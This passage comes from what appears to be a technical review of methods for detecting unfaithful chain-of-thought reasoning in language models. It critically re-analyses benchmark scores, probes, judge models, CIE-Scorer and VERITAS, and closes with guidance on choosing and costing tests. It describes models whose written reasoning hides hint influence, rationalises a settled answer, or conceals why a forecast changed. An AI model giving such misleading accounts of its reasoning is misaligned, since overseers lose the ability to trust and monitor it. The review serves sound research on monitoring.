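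Adding mistakes was the best counterfactual test in FaithCoT-Bench but close to chance here. Both results can be right, because the test's best FaithCoT-Bench scores came from algebra problems, where the answer depends on each step. A model edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France can answer "no" without relying on any explanation, so changing a word in the explanation has little effect on the answer, whether or not the explanation was faithful.

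## How accuracy changes with the answer, the domain and the model

Most of the scores so far pool traces with right and wrong answers. To see how much this matters, Angdembay and colleagues scored a rule that uses the answer key to flag every trace with a wrong answer and pass the rest. On 633 FINE-CoT traces from Llama and Qwen, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.696. The best metric they tried, the step-removal score read in reverse, reached 0.651.

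The rule does well because 69% of the unfaithful traces in the current release have wrong answers, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. If you draw one trace of each kind at random, only the unfaithful one has a wrong answer in about 49% of pairs. In another 42%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the rule does no better than chance and picks the unfaithful trace half the time. Its accuracy across all pairs is therefore about 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70.

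In Shen and colleagues' earlier published count, only 52% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, and the same calculation gives 0.64. Nobody can rerun the metrics on those older labels, so the rule's lead may be specific to the current release. Even in the current release, its lead over the step-removal score is uncertain (0.045, 95% interval -0.006 to 0.098).

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, saw the question, the options and the trace but not the right answer. It reached 0.782 on all 1,303 coded traces, compared with 0.703 for the answer-key rule, so it must detect something besides wrong answers. Part of its success may still come from spotting mistakes, because its scores also predict which answers are wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684.

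### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

A detector that only detects wrong answers can't rank two traces whose answers are both wrong or both right. Its AUROC would be 0.5 within each of these groups, so scoring wrong-answer and right-answer traces separately shows whether a detector can do more than detect wrong answers.

Angdembay and colleagues included two signals in this comparison that FaithCoT-Bench doesn't have. The first is the number of steps that, according to a small language model, don't follow from the question and the earlier steps. For the second, they mapped which earlier steps each step relies on and measured how far back those links reach. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

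| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.530 (0.462 to 0.598) | 0.667 (0.592 to 0.736) |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.481 (0.408 to 0.549) | 0.659 (0.588 to 0.730) |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.541 (0.476 to 0.608) | 0.626 (0.556 to 0.696) |
| Longest link between steps | 0.493 (0.424 to 0.561) | 0.562 (0.491 to 0.634) |
| Number of steps | 0.547 (0.480 to 0.615) | 0.622 (0.552 to 0.691) |
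| Judge model | 0.679 (0.633 to 0.721) | 0.830 (0.786 to 0.872) |

Each interval covers the middle 95% of AUROCs from 2,000 new samples of the traces, drawn with repeats allowed. On wrong answers, every metric's interval includes 0.5, so the results are consistent with guessing. They are also consistent with a weak signal, since the step-removal score's interval extends to 0.598.

A metric that beats chance in only one group doesn't necessarily perform better there, because the two groups' intervals may overlap. Comparing the groups directly shows a clear difference for the step-removal score (0.136), prefix instability (0.178) and the judge (0.152). For unsupported steps, the difference is 0.085 and its interval includes zero.

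The judge's score of 0.679 on wrong answers somewhat overstates its performance. That score covers traces from all four models, while the metrics cover only Llama's and Qwen's. On the same 270 traces as the metrics, the judge scored 0.635. Within any one model's traces it scored between 0.599 and 0.657, so the pooled score partly reflects differences between models and question sets. For wrong answers from a single model, a tester should expect a score closer to 0.63.

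Unfaithful traces are harder to detect when the answer is wrong, and one likely reason is that faithful traces with wrong answers also have faults. When the answer is right, a faithful trace usually has no visible faults, so a gap or contradiction stands out. In the jacket example, a model that really taxes the full price writes the same bad step as one that invents it to justify the answer 68.

The judge ranks traces more accurately when the answer is right, but that doesn't make its flags on those traces more trustworthy, because fewer of them are unfaithful: 14% (107 of 789), compared with 45% of traces with wrong answers. A detector that flags 75% of unfaithful traces and 25% of faithful ones would raise about 80 correct flags and 170 false alarms on the traces with right answers.

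### Longer traces look more suspicious

Among traces with right answers, the total number of steps separates faithful from unfaithful traces about as well as the number of unsupported steps does. Suppose one step in five fails the support check in every trace. A five-step trace then has one unsupported step and a ten-step trace has two, so the count makes the longer trace look less faithful. When Angdembay and colleagues divided the number of unsupported steps by the total number of steps, the AUROC fell to 0.528 on right answers and 0.507 on wrong ones.

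Length explains little of the other two results. With length controlled for, the step-removal score still reached 0.643 on right answers and prefix instability reached 0.648. Of the three metrics that beat chance on right answers, one mostly measures the number of steps, and the other two beat chance only when their scores are reversed.

It isn't clear why annotators labelled longer traces unfaithful more often. Hard questions may need more steps and also lead to more rationalising, or each extra step may give an annotator another chance to find a fault.

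A cut-off based on trace length would probably not carry over to other models, because developers can change that length through training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of training models to write less: a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. Faithfulness mostly fell, but some methods shortened traces by 40% to 65% without reducing faithfulness, and in one case faithfulness rose. One model could also write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor.

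### Did the annotators know which answers were wrong?

If the annotators knew the right answers, they may have looked harder for faults in traces that ended at wrong ones. The 69% share and the 0.696 would then partly reflect that extra scrutiny. Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection and think it plausible that the annotators could see whether an answer was correct. In the instructions they print, Shen and colleagues mention no answer key and tell annotators not to judge correctness, but an expert can often work out the answer anyway.

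Angdembay and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the results split the same way when they use the yes-or-no label instead of the four-way code, which has correctness built into it. This is weak evidence, because both labels come from the same annotation effort and agree on 95.7% of traces.

They also cite the hint-induced traces, which involve no annotators and all end at right answers. The step-removal score is reversed on these traces too, which supports the reversal. But because the set has no wrong answers, it can't be used to test whether detectors do worse on them.

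Their third reply is that a probe could partly separate Llama's faithful wrong answers from its unfaithful ones, although every metric failed to do so. A bias towards calling wrong answers unfaithful wouldn't explain this, since all of these answers are wrong. This is the best of the three replies, though the probe might have learned which features of a trace the annotators disliked.

The objection weakens the claim about where unfaithfulness occurs more than it weakens the scores within each group, because an annotator who knows that two answers are wrong still has to judge whether each trace is faithful. But if honest errors are hard to distinguish from invented ones, the labels for wrong answers may contain more mistakes, which would lower every detector's score on those answers. Shen and colleagues don't report annotator agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

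The link between wrong answers and unfaithful traces may also depend on how unfaithfulness is defined. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on steps that do not support it in meaning. It found no consistently clear association between this measure and correctness. However, the model tended to be less certain about answers that were less faithful in this sense, with correlations from 0.330 to 0.796.

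### Algebra is the exception

The judge's AUROC also varies by question set:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.624 | 0.799 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.604 | 0.724 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.636 | 0.714 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in fields that demand specialist or factual knowledge. The results for right answers fit this, but for wrong answers, detection is about as hard in logic as in biomedicine and is easy only in algebra.

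A judge can check an algebra solution by solving the problem itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right probably can't assess the reasoning reliably. This would explain why the judge does almost as well on algebra traces when the answer is wrong, but nobody has tested the explanation on these traces. The 0.880 figure may also rest on few traces, because the earlier count of FINE-CoT found only 11 faithful algebra traces with wrong answers.

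The biomedical result for right answers is even less reliable. HLE-Bio supplies 29% of the traces with wrong answers but only 1.5% of those with right answers, or about 12 traces. If five of the 12 were unfaithful, there would be 35 pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, and an AUROC of 0.714 would mean that the judge ranked 25 of those pairs correctly.

This imbalance also inflates the judge's overall drop from right to wrong answers, which is 0.152 across all traces but averages 0.109 within question sets.

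### Planted mistakes in algebra and in factual questions

Planted mistakes should work better as a test in algebra, where steps usually depend on earlier ones, than in factual questions, where the mistakes are often in side remarks. In the "coma" trace, for example, a false claim about what causes a coma probably wouldn't change the answer.

Shen and colleagues support the claim about algebra with F1 scores of 66.7 for Llama and 59.2 for Qwen. The 59.2 is probably a misprint for 29.2. Qwen's results on the other edit tests imply that 36 of its 87 algebra traces were unfaithful. Given those totals, the planted-mistake test must have flagged 12 traces, seven of them correctly, to produce the published accuracy (60.9%) and kappa (10.7). Its F1 would then be 14/(14 + 34), or 29.2. The correction would lower the test's average F1 on the two open models from 52 to 48.

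Kappa, again multiplied by 100, gives a less tidy picture of planted mistakes:

| Traces from | Algebra | Misconceptions | Logic | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.9 | 30.1 | 6.1 | -15.2 |
| **Mean** | **34.2** | **22.7** | **17.4** | **5.2** |

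Algebra has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from Llama, where the test caught 14 of 22 unfaithful traces and raised six false alarms. Gemini's scores on algebra and misconceptions are nearly equal, and Qwen's algebra score is its lowest. GPT-4o-mini's algebra score of 42.1 may depend on very few cases, since its results on three other edits imply that only five of its 73 algebra traces were unfaithful. There is good reason to expect planted mistakes to work better in algebra, but the benchmark clearly supports this only for Llama.

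*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished trace takes its answer mainly from wherever the text states it, such as a closing "the answer is 66". This would also make changed answers in mathematics harder to interpret. An error in that line would change the answer, but an error in an earlier calculation often wouldn't, even if the model used that calculation when it first wrote the trace. A difference in results between algebra and factual questions could then partly reflect where the traces in each set state their answers.

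Showing that a model needs its trace doesn't show that the trace is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school maths, notes that a monitor can read a trace the model needed and still see the wrong derivation.

### Are stronger models harder to judge?

Shen and colleagues say detection is harder with more advanced models, whose explanations are more polished. One of their examples is the whole-trace judge's F1 on TruthfulQA, which falls from 76.1 on Qwen's traces to 52.6 on GPT-4o-mini's and 50.9 on Gemini's.

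Much of that fall could come from the base rate of unfaithful traces. The edit tests' results imply that 34 of Qwen's 97 TruthfulQA traces and 20 of GPT-4o-mini's 98 were unfaithful. A detector that flagged every trace would score 52 on Qwen's and 34 on GPT-4o-mini's, a drop of 18 points without any change in the quality of the explanations.

Kappa depends less on the base rate, so the next table uses it to compare the two FaithCoT-Bench judges. The table also gives the AUROC of Angdembay and colleagues' judge on wrong answers. It leaves out the whole-trace judge's kappas on AQuA because they don't fit that judge's other published figures.

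| Traces from | Whole-trace judge, LogiQA | Step checker, LogiQA | Step checker, AQuA | AUROC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 17.0 | 48.1 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 33.8 | 29.5 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 0.642 |

On LogiQA, the whole-trace judge does best on GPT-4o-mini and worst on Gemini, the two closed models that Shen and colleagues group together as more advanced. The judge's scores imply that it flagged about half of Gemini's traces, although only about a quarter were unfaithful. The step checker does better on both closed models than on the open ones on LogiQA, but worse on AQuA. In the last column, the scores differ little between models and are lowest for Llama.

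These results don't show that stronger models are harder to judge, and four models are too few to separate a model's strength from its writing style. GPT-4o-mini was judging its own traces, which might have affected its position in the last column, but leaving them out changes the judge's overall AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.777.

### Newer models

The four models are now old, and FINE-CoT contains no traces from the reasoning models released in 2026. The accuracy of these detectors on the newest models' long traces is therefore largely unknown.

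If detectors transfer badly, results from older models are a poor guide to how well they work on newer ones. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of detector on 14,996 traces from eight model families, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-4o. Moving a detector to new subjects, models or languages lowered its AUROC by at least 0.15. Detectors scored 0.58 to 0.66 when moved to another model in the same family, and 0.52 to 0.60 when moved from open models to models available only through an API. Training on three or four models at once raised the transfer score to 0.65.

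These figures need independent confirmation. Mohammad and colleagues say Lanham and colleagues found that larger models are generally more faithful, but that study concluded the opposite. In Mohammad and colleagues' own results, more than 80% of the disagreement between a detector's verdicts came from random variation between runs, not from the change of setting, which complicates conclusions about transfer.

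Davies and Bearman find that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness in different ways. They suggest that an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues could help compare models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, but that result describes the model as a whole and doesn't show which of its traces are unfaithful.

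## What reading the model's internal activations adds

Once the four steps are written, both jacket models give B a probability of 0.97, so the final probabilities separate them no better than the text does. Llama-3.1-8B computes these probabilities by passing each token through 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for that token, called its activations. Two runs can end with the same words and probabilities and still differ in their activations, perhaps because one model already favoured B before it wrote anything.

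*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model may follow several lines of calculation at once, while its written chain describes only one. It recommends linking each written step to particular activations, then disabling those activations to see whether the answer changes. Few detectors do this, and most instead look for a pattern in the activations that tends to accompany unfaithful traces.

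### How a probe works

The simplest probes need only averages. To predict whether a model will answer yes or no, a tester records its activations on many questions and computes one average for the yes answers (*μ*-yes) and one for the no answers (*μ*-no). The probe is the difference between them:

*w* = *μ*-yes - *μ*-no

The score for a new activation *x* is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then *w* is (2, -1). A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 0.66 and one of (1, 2.5) scores -0.08, so the first more strongly suggests that the model will answer yes. Other probes learn their weights by logistic regression but also reduce a long list of numbers to one score.

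With 4,096 activation values per trace and 144 labelled traces, a probe can fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore score probes on traces left out of training and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels. Angdembay and colleagues also compressed the activations to 50 values per trace. When they reported a probe's score at its best layer, they used the best layer for the shuffled-label probes too.

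### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained averaging probes on five small open models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used the probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before it had written anything.

| Task | AUROC, range over five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without a trace | Gemma 2 9B accuracy with a trace |
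|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the traces generally helped most, which suggests that the models worked out those answers as they wrote. On the other tasks, a high probe score, like a flat answer-tracing curve, could mean either that the model is rationalising or that the question is easy. The models were also usually right, so a probe that detected only whether a sentence about sport was plausible would predict their answers well.

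A model can still change an answer that a probe can predict. The probes predicted answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with one arguing for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the questions tested.

They also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes. This changed the answer more often than adding an equally large random vector at right angles to *w*. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Other steered traces had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the steering continued at every token, it shows that the direction can affect the answer during writing, but not that the state before the first word decided it. In a reasoning model, steering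 changed few answers in either direction.

In a hint test, it is harder to tell whether a model that gives the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to distinguish these cases in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For two of their three kinds of hint, they removed traces that mentioned the hint. Their probes were non-linear and scored each activation by its similarity to labelled examples.

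Probes applied at the end of the trace beat GPT-5-nano, a small judge model that read the whole trace and was told about the hint. The lead was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Probes applied before the first word of the trace did about as well as the judge. In a harder version of the task, which included cases where the model would resist the hint, these early probes had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

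How well a probe detects a hint depends on where in the trace the tester takes the activations. In one experiment with Qwen, a separate probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. However, the end-of-trace probes also recovered the hint well when the model had ignored it, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

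A stronger judge might close the gap with the probes. The labels also come from one run with the hint and one without. Because the hints named every option in turn, answers changed by the hint were probably wrong more often than answers the model would have given anyway, so a probe that detected only whether an answer was wrong could have scored well.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a probe on a forecasting model by removing news articles from the model's prompt or adding distracting material. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but the written reasoning concealed the change. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases. It moved less than in openly explained cases with similar forecast changes, so the signal was weaker where a tester would need it most. A tester who has both forecasts also already knows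 that something changed, and the probe doesn't identify what the reasoning left out.

### Probes on human-labelled traces

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes directly on FINE-CoT's human labels, with separate probes for right and wrong answers. The p-values account for choosing the best layer.

| Model and answers | Traces | AUROC, best layer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers | 144 | 0.709 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
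| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers | 126 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answers | 163 | 0.759 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answers | 200 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The first row is the most interesting because no metric in the same study detectably beat chance on wrong answers. When the experimenters chose the layer using only training data, the Llama probe still averaged 0.67 ± 0.08. It scored between 0.60 and 0.71 on question sets it was not trained on. A classifier trained on the traces' text scored below 0.5, so the probe seems to detect something that this classifier could not find in the wording.

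Qwen shows the reverse pattern, with a significant result only for right answers. But Llama's AUROC for right answers is higher than Qwen's, and it is not significant largely because that group contains only 26 unfaithful traces. With more labelled traces, the difference between the models might disappear.

Probes trained on wrong answers did not transfer to right answers, and probes trained on right answers did not transfer to wrong ones. Scores averaged across layers were between 0.52 and 0.57, and none was significant. With so few traces, the test might have missed a direction that both groups share. But if each group needs its own probe, a tester has to know whether an answer is right before choosing one, and testers often don't know that.

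Probes may be more useful alongside a judge. On Llama's 144 traces with wrong answers, the scores of the probe and the GPT-4o-mini judge were almost uncorrelated (0.05), so they tended to make different mistakes. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656. Averaging their standardised scores gave 0.699, which is 0.10 higher than the judge alone (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). A tester would most want a second opinion on the 48 traces where the judge's scores were neither high nor low. The probe's AUROC on those was only 0.536, though 48 traces are too few to rule out a useful signal.

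### CIE-Scorer: comparing two maps of the reasoning

Probes reduce a trace to one score without showing how the model calculated anything. In May 2026, Shen and colleagues introduced CIE-Scorer, which tries to compare the model's calculation with its written reasoning, sentence by sentence. It works as follows:

1. **Select tokens.** In each sentence, the method discards the tokens about which the model was most certain. It replaces each remaining token, regenerates the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. It keeps a few tokens with large effects. In "10% of 60 is 6", it might keep "60" and drop "of".
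2. **Trace a circuit.** A simplified copy of the model expresses the activations as a small number of active features. The method maps which features at the selected tokens contributed to the model's prediction at the last of them. The strength of each link is the feature's activation multiplied by its effect on the next feature.
3. **Compress.** A neural network for graphs turns each sentence's circuit into a short list of numbers, usually 256.
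4. **Represent the written sentence.** The method averages the model's activations from layer 15 over the sentence, and a second small network converts the result to the same format.
5. **Build two graphs.** One graph uses the circuit lists and the other uses the sentence lists. In both, each sentence links to the next one and to later sentences with similar lists.
6. **Measure the distance.** A larger distance between the graphs counts as stronger evidence of unfaithfulness.

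The last step uses the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance. It looks for the cheapest way to match the sentences in one graph with those in the other. A match costs more if the two sentences have different lists, or if their links to other sentences differ in strength. In symbols, the distance is the minimum over all matchings *π* of

Σ [*α*(*A*₁(*i*, *j*) - *A*₂(*k*, *l*))² + (1 - *α*)‖*X*₁(*i*) - *X*₂(*k*)‖²] *π*(*i*, *k*) *π*(*j*, *l*),

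where *X* holds the lists, *A* holds the link strengths, and *α* sets how much the links count. The sum runs over every pair of sentences *i* and *j* in the first graph and *k* and *l* in the second.

The networks learn from labelled traces to reduce the distance for faithful traces and increase it, up to a set margin, for unfaithful ones, so a small distance for faithful traces is partly a product of the training. Both graphs are built from the model's activations, including the one meant to represent the written text. The links between sentences are based on order and similarity, so neither graph shows whether the model used the 60 from step 2 when it calculated the tax in step 3.

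The next table compares F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on Llama's traces. For the edit tests and logit signals, it shows the best method's score on each question set.

| Question set | Best edit test | Best logit signal | Judge | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 52.6 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.7 | 50.5 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| AQuA | 66.7 | 30.8 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 51.6 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 79.7 |

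CIE-Scorer comes first on all four, but it leads the best alternative by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. Shen and colleagues give no error margins or test-set sizes. Even if they tested on all 87 Llama traces that the benchmark scored on LogiQA, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The comparison also seems to leave out the strongest judge. The judge it includes has an F1 of 59.4 on LogiQA, the same figure that FaithCoT-Bench reports for its step checker. On LogiQA, the benchmark's whole-trace judge beat CIE-Scorer on accuracy (73.6% against 69.0%) and corrected F1 (about 68 against 60.8). On HLE-Bio, the whole-trace judge scored 79.2, almost the same as CIE-Scorer.

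(A second table in the CIE-Scorer paper appears to swap the results for AQuA and HLE-Bio. If the second table is right, CIE-Scorer scored 72.2 on HLE-Bio, below answer tracing.)

Of the two kinds of unfaithful trace, post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences between matched sentences (0.58) than with differences in their links (0.22), while spurious chains correlated more with differences in the links (0.61) than between the sentences (0.24). If this pattern holds elsewhere, the distance could indicate which kind of unfaithfulness a trace has.

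CIE-Scorer transferred poorly to and from algebra, usually scoring less than half the F1 it achieved when trained on the target set. Training on HLE-Bio gave a slightly better score on LogiQA than training on LogiQA itself, but HLE-Bio has only about 40 Llama traces, so the difference is probably noise.

### VERITAS: turning activations into words

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced VERITAS, which converts activations into words before classifying them. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia gives a matrix *J* for each layer:

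*J*ₗ = average of Σ ∂*h*(final layer, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J* converts it to the form the model uses just before choosing a word. The lens can then list the words the activation makes more likely, even if the model never writes them.

To find useful words, the experimenters paired a faithful and an unfaithful trace for the same question and averaged the differences in their activations at each layer and each fifth of the trace. They kept the words that best matched the faithful side, which they call anchors. For a new trace, they compute three sets of features:

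- **Map** records how strongly the activations match the anchors at each layer and each fifth of the trace.
- **Profile** records the average match for each anchor word separately.
- **Dynamics** records whether the matches keep changing in the same direction from one layer or fifth to the next.

A logistic regression trained on labelled traces uses these features to classify each trace as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares its balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5, with that of a trained probe that uses only the last token of the trace.

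| Question set | VERITAS, Qwen3 | Last-token probe, Qwen3 | VERITAS, Llama | Last-token probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| LogiQA | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.768 | 0.559 | 0.773 | 0.625 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.621 | 0.558 |
| **Mean** | **0.723** | **0.592** | **0.701** | **0.621** |

VERITAS also beat the simpler methods that Wang and colleagues tested, though its lead over answer tracing was only 0.010 on LogiQA with Qwen3. A second probe, trained on tokens from the whole trace, reached 0.726 and 0.709 on TruthfulQA, so the table overstates VERITAS's advantage there. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature combination with the highest balanced accuracy, which slightly favours VERITAS. In a separate test that varied how they grouped the layers, the full detector averaged 0.695 with Qwen3.

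Part of VERITAS's success may come from detecting wrong answers. When one of two traces for the same question is faithful and the other is unfaithful, the unfaithful one is more likely to have a wrong answer, so the anchors may partly reflect correctness. The answer-key rule does about as well as VERITAS, with an AUROC of 0.703, which is the same as balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no rule. Evaluating VERITAS separately on traces with right and wrong answers would show how much it adds beyond detecting wrong answers.

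VERITAS also takes its activations from Qwen3 or Llama as they process finished traces, most of which other models generated. For traces from other models, it works more like a judge model than a test of the computation that produced them.

VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when it was trained on one question set and tested on another. These percentages make the result look better than it is, because random guessing would score about 69% of the Qwen3 average. The balanced accuracy itself falls to roughly 0.64.

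### Comparing trained detectors with untrained ones

CIE-Scorer and VERITAS were trained on labelled traces, while the judges and most of the edit tests and logit signals they were compared with were not. Part of their advantage may therefore come from learning how the annotators tend to label traces. Neither comparison includes a text classifier trained on the same labels, which would be a fairer baseline.

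Probes that read a model's activations may not outperform classifiers that read only its text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* used probes to detect whether a model's reasoning about software security contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes had average AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but text classifiers did about as well on the same passages. A probe's high score may therefore only mean that the activations reflect what the model has written.

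### Decodable does not mean used

Even when a probe detects information that isn't in the chain of thought, the model may not use it. For example, the activations could contain the user's "I think it's B" while the model calculates its answer, 66, from the numbers. To check, the tester has to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

In the software security study, replacing the part of the activations along a probe's direction with its average value could change the answer. Angdembay and colleagues steered 51 traces along the direction that separated Llama's faithful and unfaithful wrong answers. A strong push towards the unfaithful side changed 22% of answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. An equally strong push the other way changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. They describe this evidence as weak. A changed answer also shows only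 that the direction affects the answer, not that it makes a trace unfaithful.

These methods all need a model's weights, so outside testers can't apply them directly to closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. They can have an open model read a closed model's trace, as Wang and colleagues did with traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But if the two jacket models were closed, the open model would read the same question and the same four lines for both, so its activations would be identical.

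## Choosing, calibrating and reporting a test

Published rankings are a poor guide to which test to run on a new batch of traces. A judge model came first in FaithCoT-Bench, but answer tracing beat a weaker judge in a comparison by Wang and colleagues. Testers will usually learn more by trying two or three tests on a few dozen traces from the batch. Which tests are worth trying depends on the kind of unfaithfulness they suspect, their access to the model and the consequences of a mistake.

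### Matching the test to the suspicion

No single test covers the following three problems, though each might lead someone to call a trace "unfaithful". A recruiter who worries that applicants' names affect a model's decisions needs a test for hidden cues. An engineer who relies on the model's calculations to check a design needs to know whether they produced the answer or it was already determined before the model wrote them. An editor who plans to publish the reasoning may care most about broken chains, where the steps don't connect.

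The tester's access to the model then narrows the choice. A hint test works on a closed model as long as the tester can see the written reasoning, but if the developer has retired the model, the tester can use only a judge model.

It also helps to put rough numbers on mistakes before running anything. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to clear a false alarm, while a missed case costs 200 minutes of repair work later. If *p* is the chance that a trace is unfaithful, reviewing it pays off when

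*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 10/210,

or about 5%. With equal costs, the bar would be 50%.

| Suspicion and access | Test | Main blind spot | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue; the tester can query the model | Remove the cue and rerun many times each way | Cues the tester didn't think of | A neutral sentence shifts the answer just as much |
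| Settled answer; the tester can edit the reasoning | Plant mistakes that lead to a known wrong option | Models that can solve the question without their steps | The model is nearly always right without writing any reasoning |
| Settled answer; the tester has token probabilities | Answer tracing | Easy questions, which also give flat curves | Labelled traces score in the opposite direction |
| Broken chain; text only | A whole-trace judge that quotes the fault | Fluent rationalisation | Many flags on sound traces |
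| Hidden cue; text only | A judge that reports whether the trace mentions the cue and whether it gives the cue as a reason | Whether the cue had any effect | A second judge disagrees on many traces |
| Settled answer or broken chain; weights and labelled traces | A probe alongside a judge | Patterns that only reflect difficulty or wrong answers | A classifier given only the question does as well |

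Mohammad and colleagues suggest another check that works for any detector. They changed traces in ten ways, seven of which, including paraphrase and translation, should leave the verdict unchanged. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages. A tester can reword 20 traces without changing their meaning and count how many verdicts change. The tester should also rerun the detector on the unaltered traces, since most of the disagreement in that study came from random variation between runs.

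### Counting the cost

The compute required for a test depends on the number of steps in the trace, *T*, and the number of samples per condition, *k*. A forward pass runs the model over existing text without generating any, so it takes much less compute than generating text of similar length.

| Test | Cost per trace | With *T* = 12 and *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 call | 1 call |
| Answer tracing | about *T* + 1 forward passes | 13 forward passes |
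| Hint test, with and without the cue | 2*k* generations | 20 generations |
| Removing each step | *T* × *k* generations | 120 generations |

If the model finishes the trace after each deletion, those 120 generations contain about as much text as 55 complete traces. Testing 1,000 traces would take 120,000 generations, or 240,000 with control runs that cut each trace at the same points without deleting anything.

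Ten samples per step is also too few for a firm conclusion about any one step. If the answer changes in 70% of edited runs and 10% of control runs, the difference has a margin of error of about 34 percentage points. With 12 steps to test, there is a 46% chance that at least one will seem to matter at the usual 5% significance level even if none does. Choosing three important steps beforehand and running each 40 times takes the same number of samples and halves the margin to 17 points.

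Many runs in a hint test are inconclusive. Young started with 29,880 hinted runs, and the model switched to the hinted answer in only 10,276 of them, about a third.

A tester can save money by having a judge read every trace and then running the expensive tests only on those it flags. This makes sense for broken chains. For hidden cues and settled answers, it would discard the fluent traces that most need testing, so picking traces at random or searching the prompts for the suspected cue is better. When a judge does screen traces, the tester should still run the expensive test on some unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the judge misses.

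### What a flag is worth

In C2-Faith, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of planted errors and flagged 29.6% of sound steps. Suppose a judge had the same rates on whole traces, and 5% of traces were unfaithful. Out of 1,000 traces, it would flag about 47 of the 50 unfaithful ones and 281 of the 950 faithful ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right. With o4-mini's rates (92.0% and 10.4%), 32% would be right.

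In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of unfaithful traces caught and *f* the share of faithful traces flagged,

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 - *b*)*f*).

Base rates of unfaithfulness vary widely. Shen and colleagues found that 20% of traces were unfaithful on biomedical questions similar to the models' usual material, and 74% on unfamiliar ones. The next table applies the two judges' rates to these figures.

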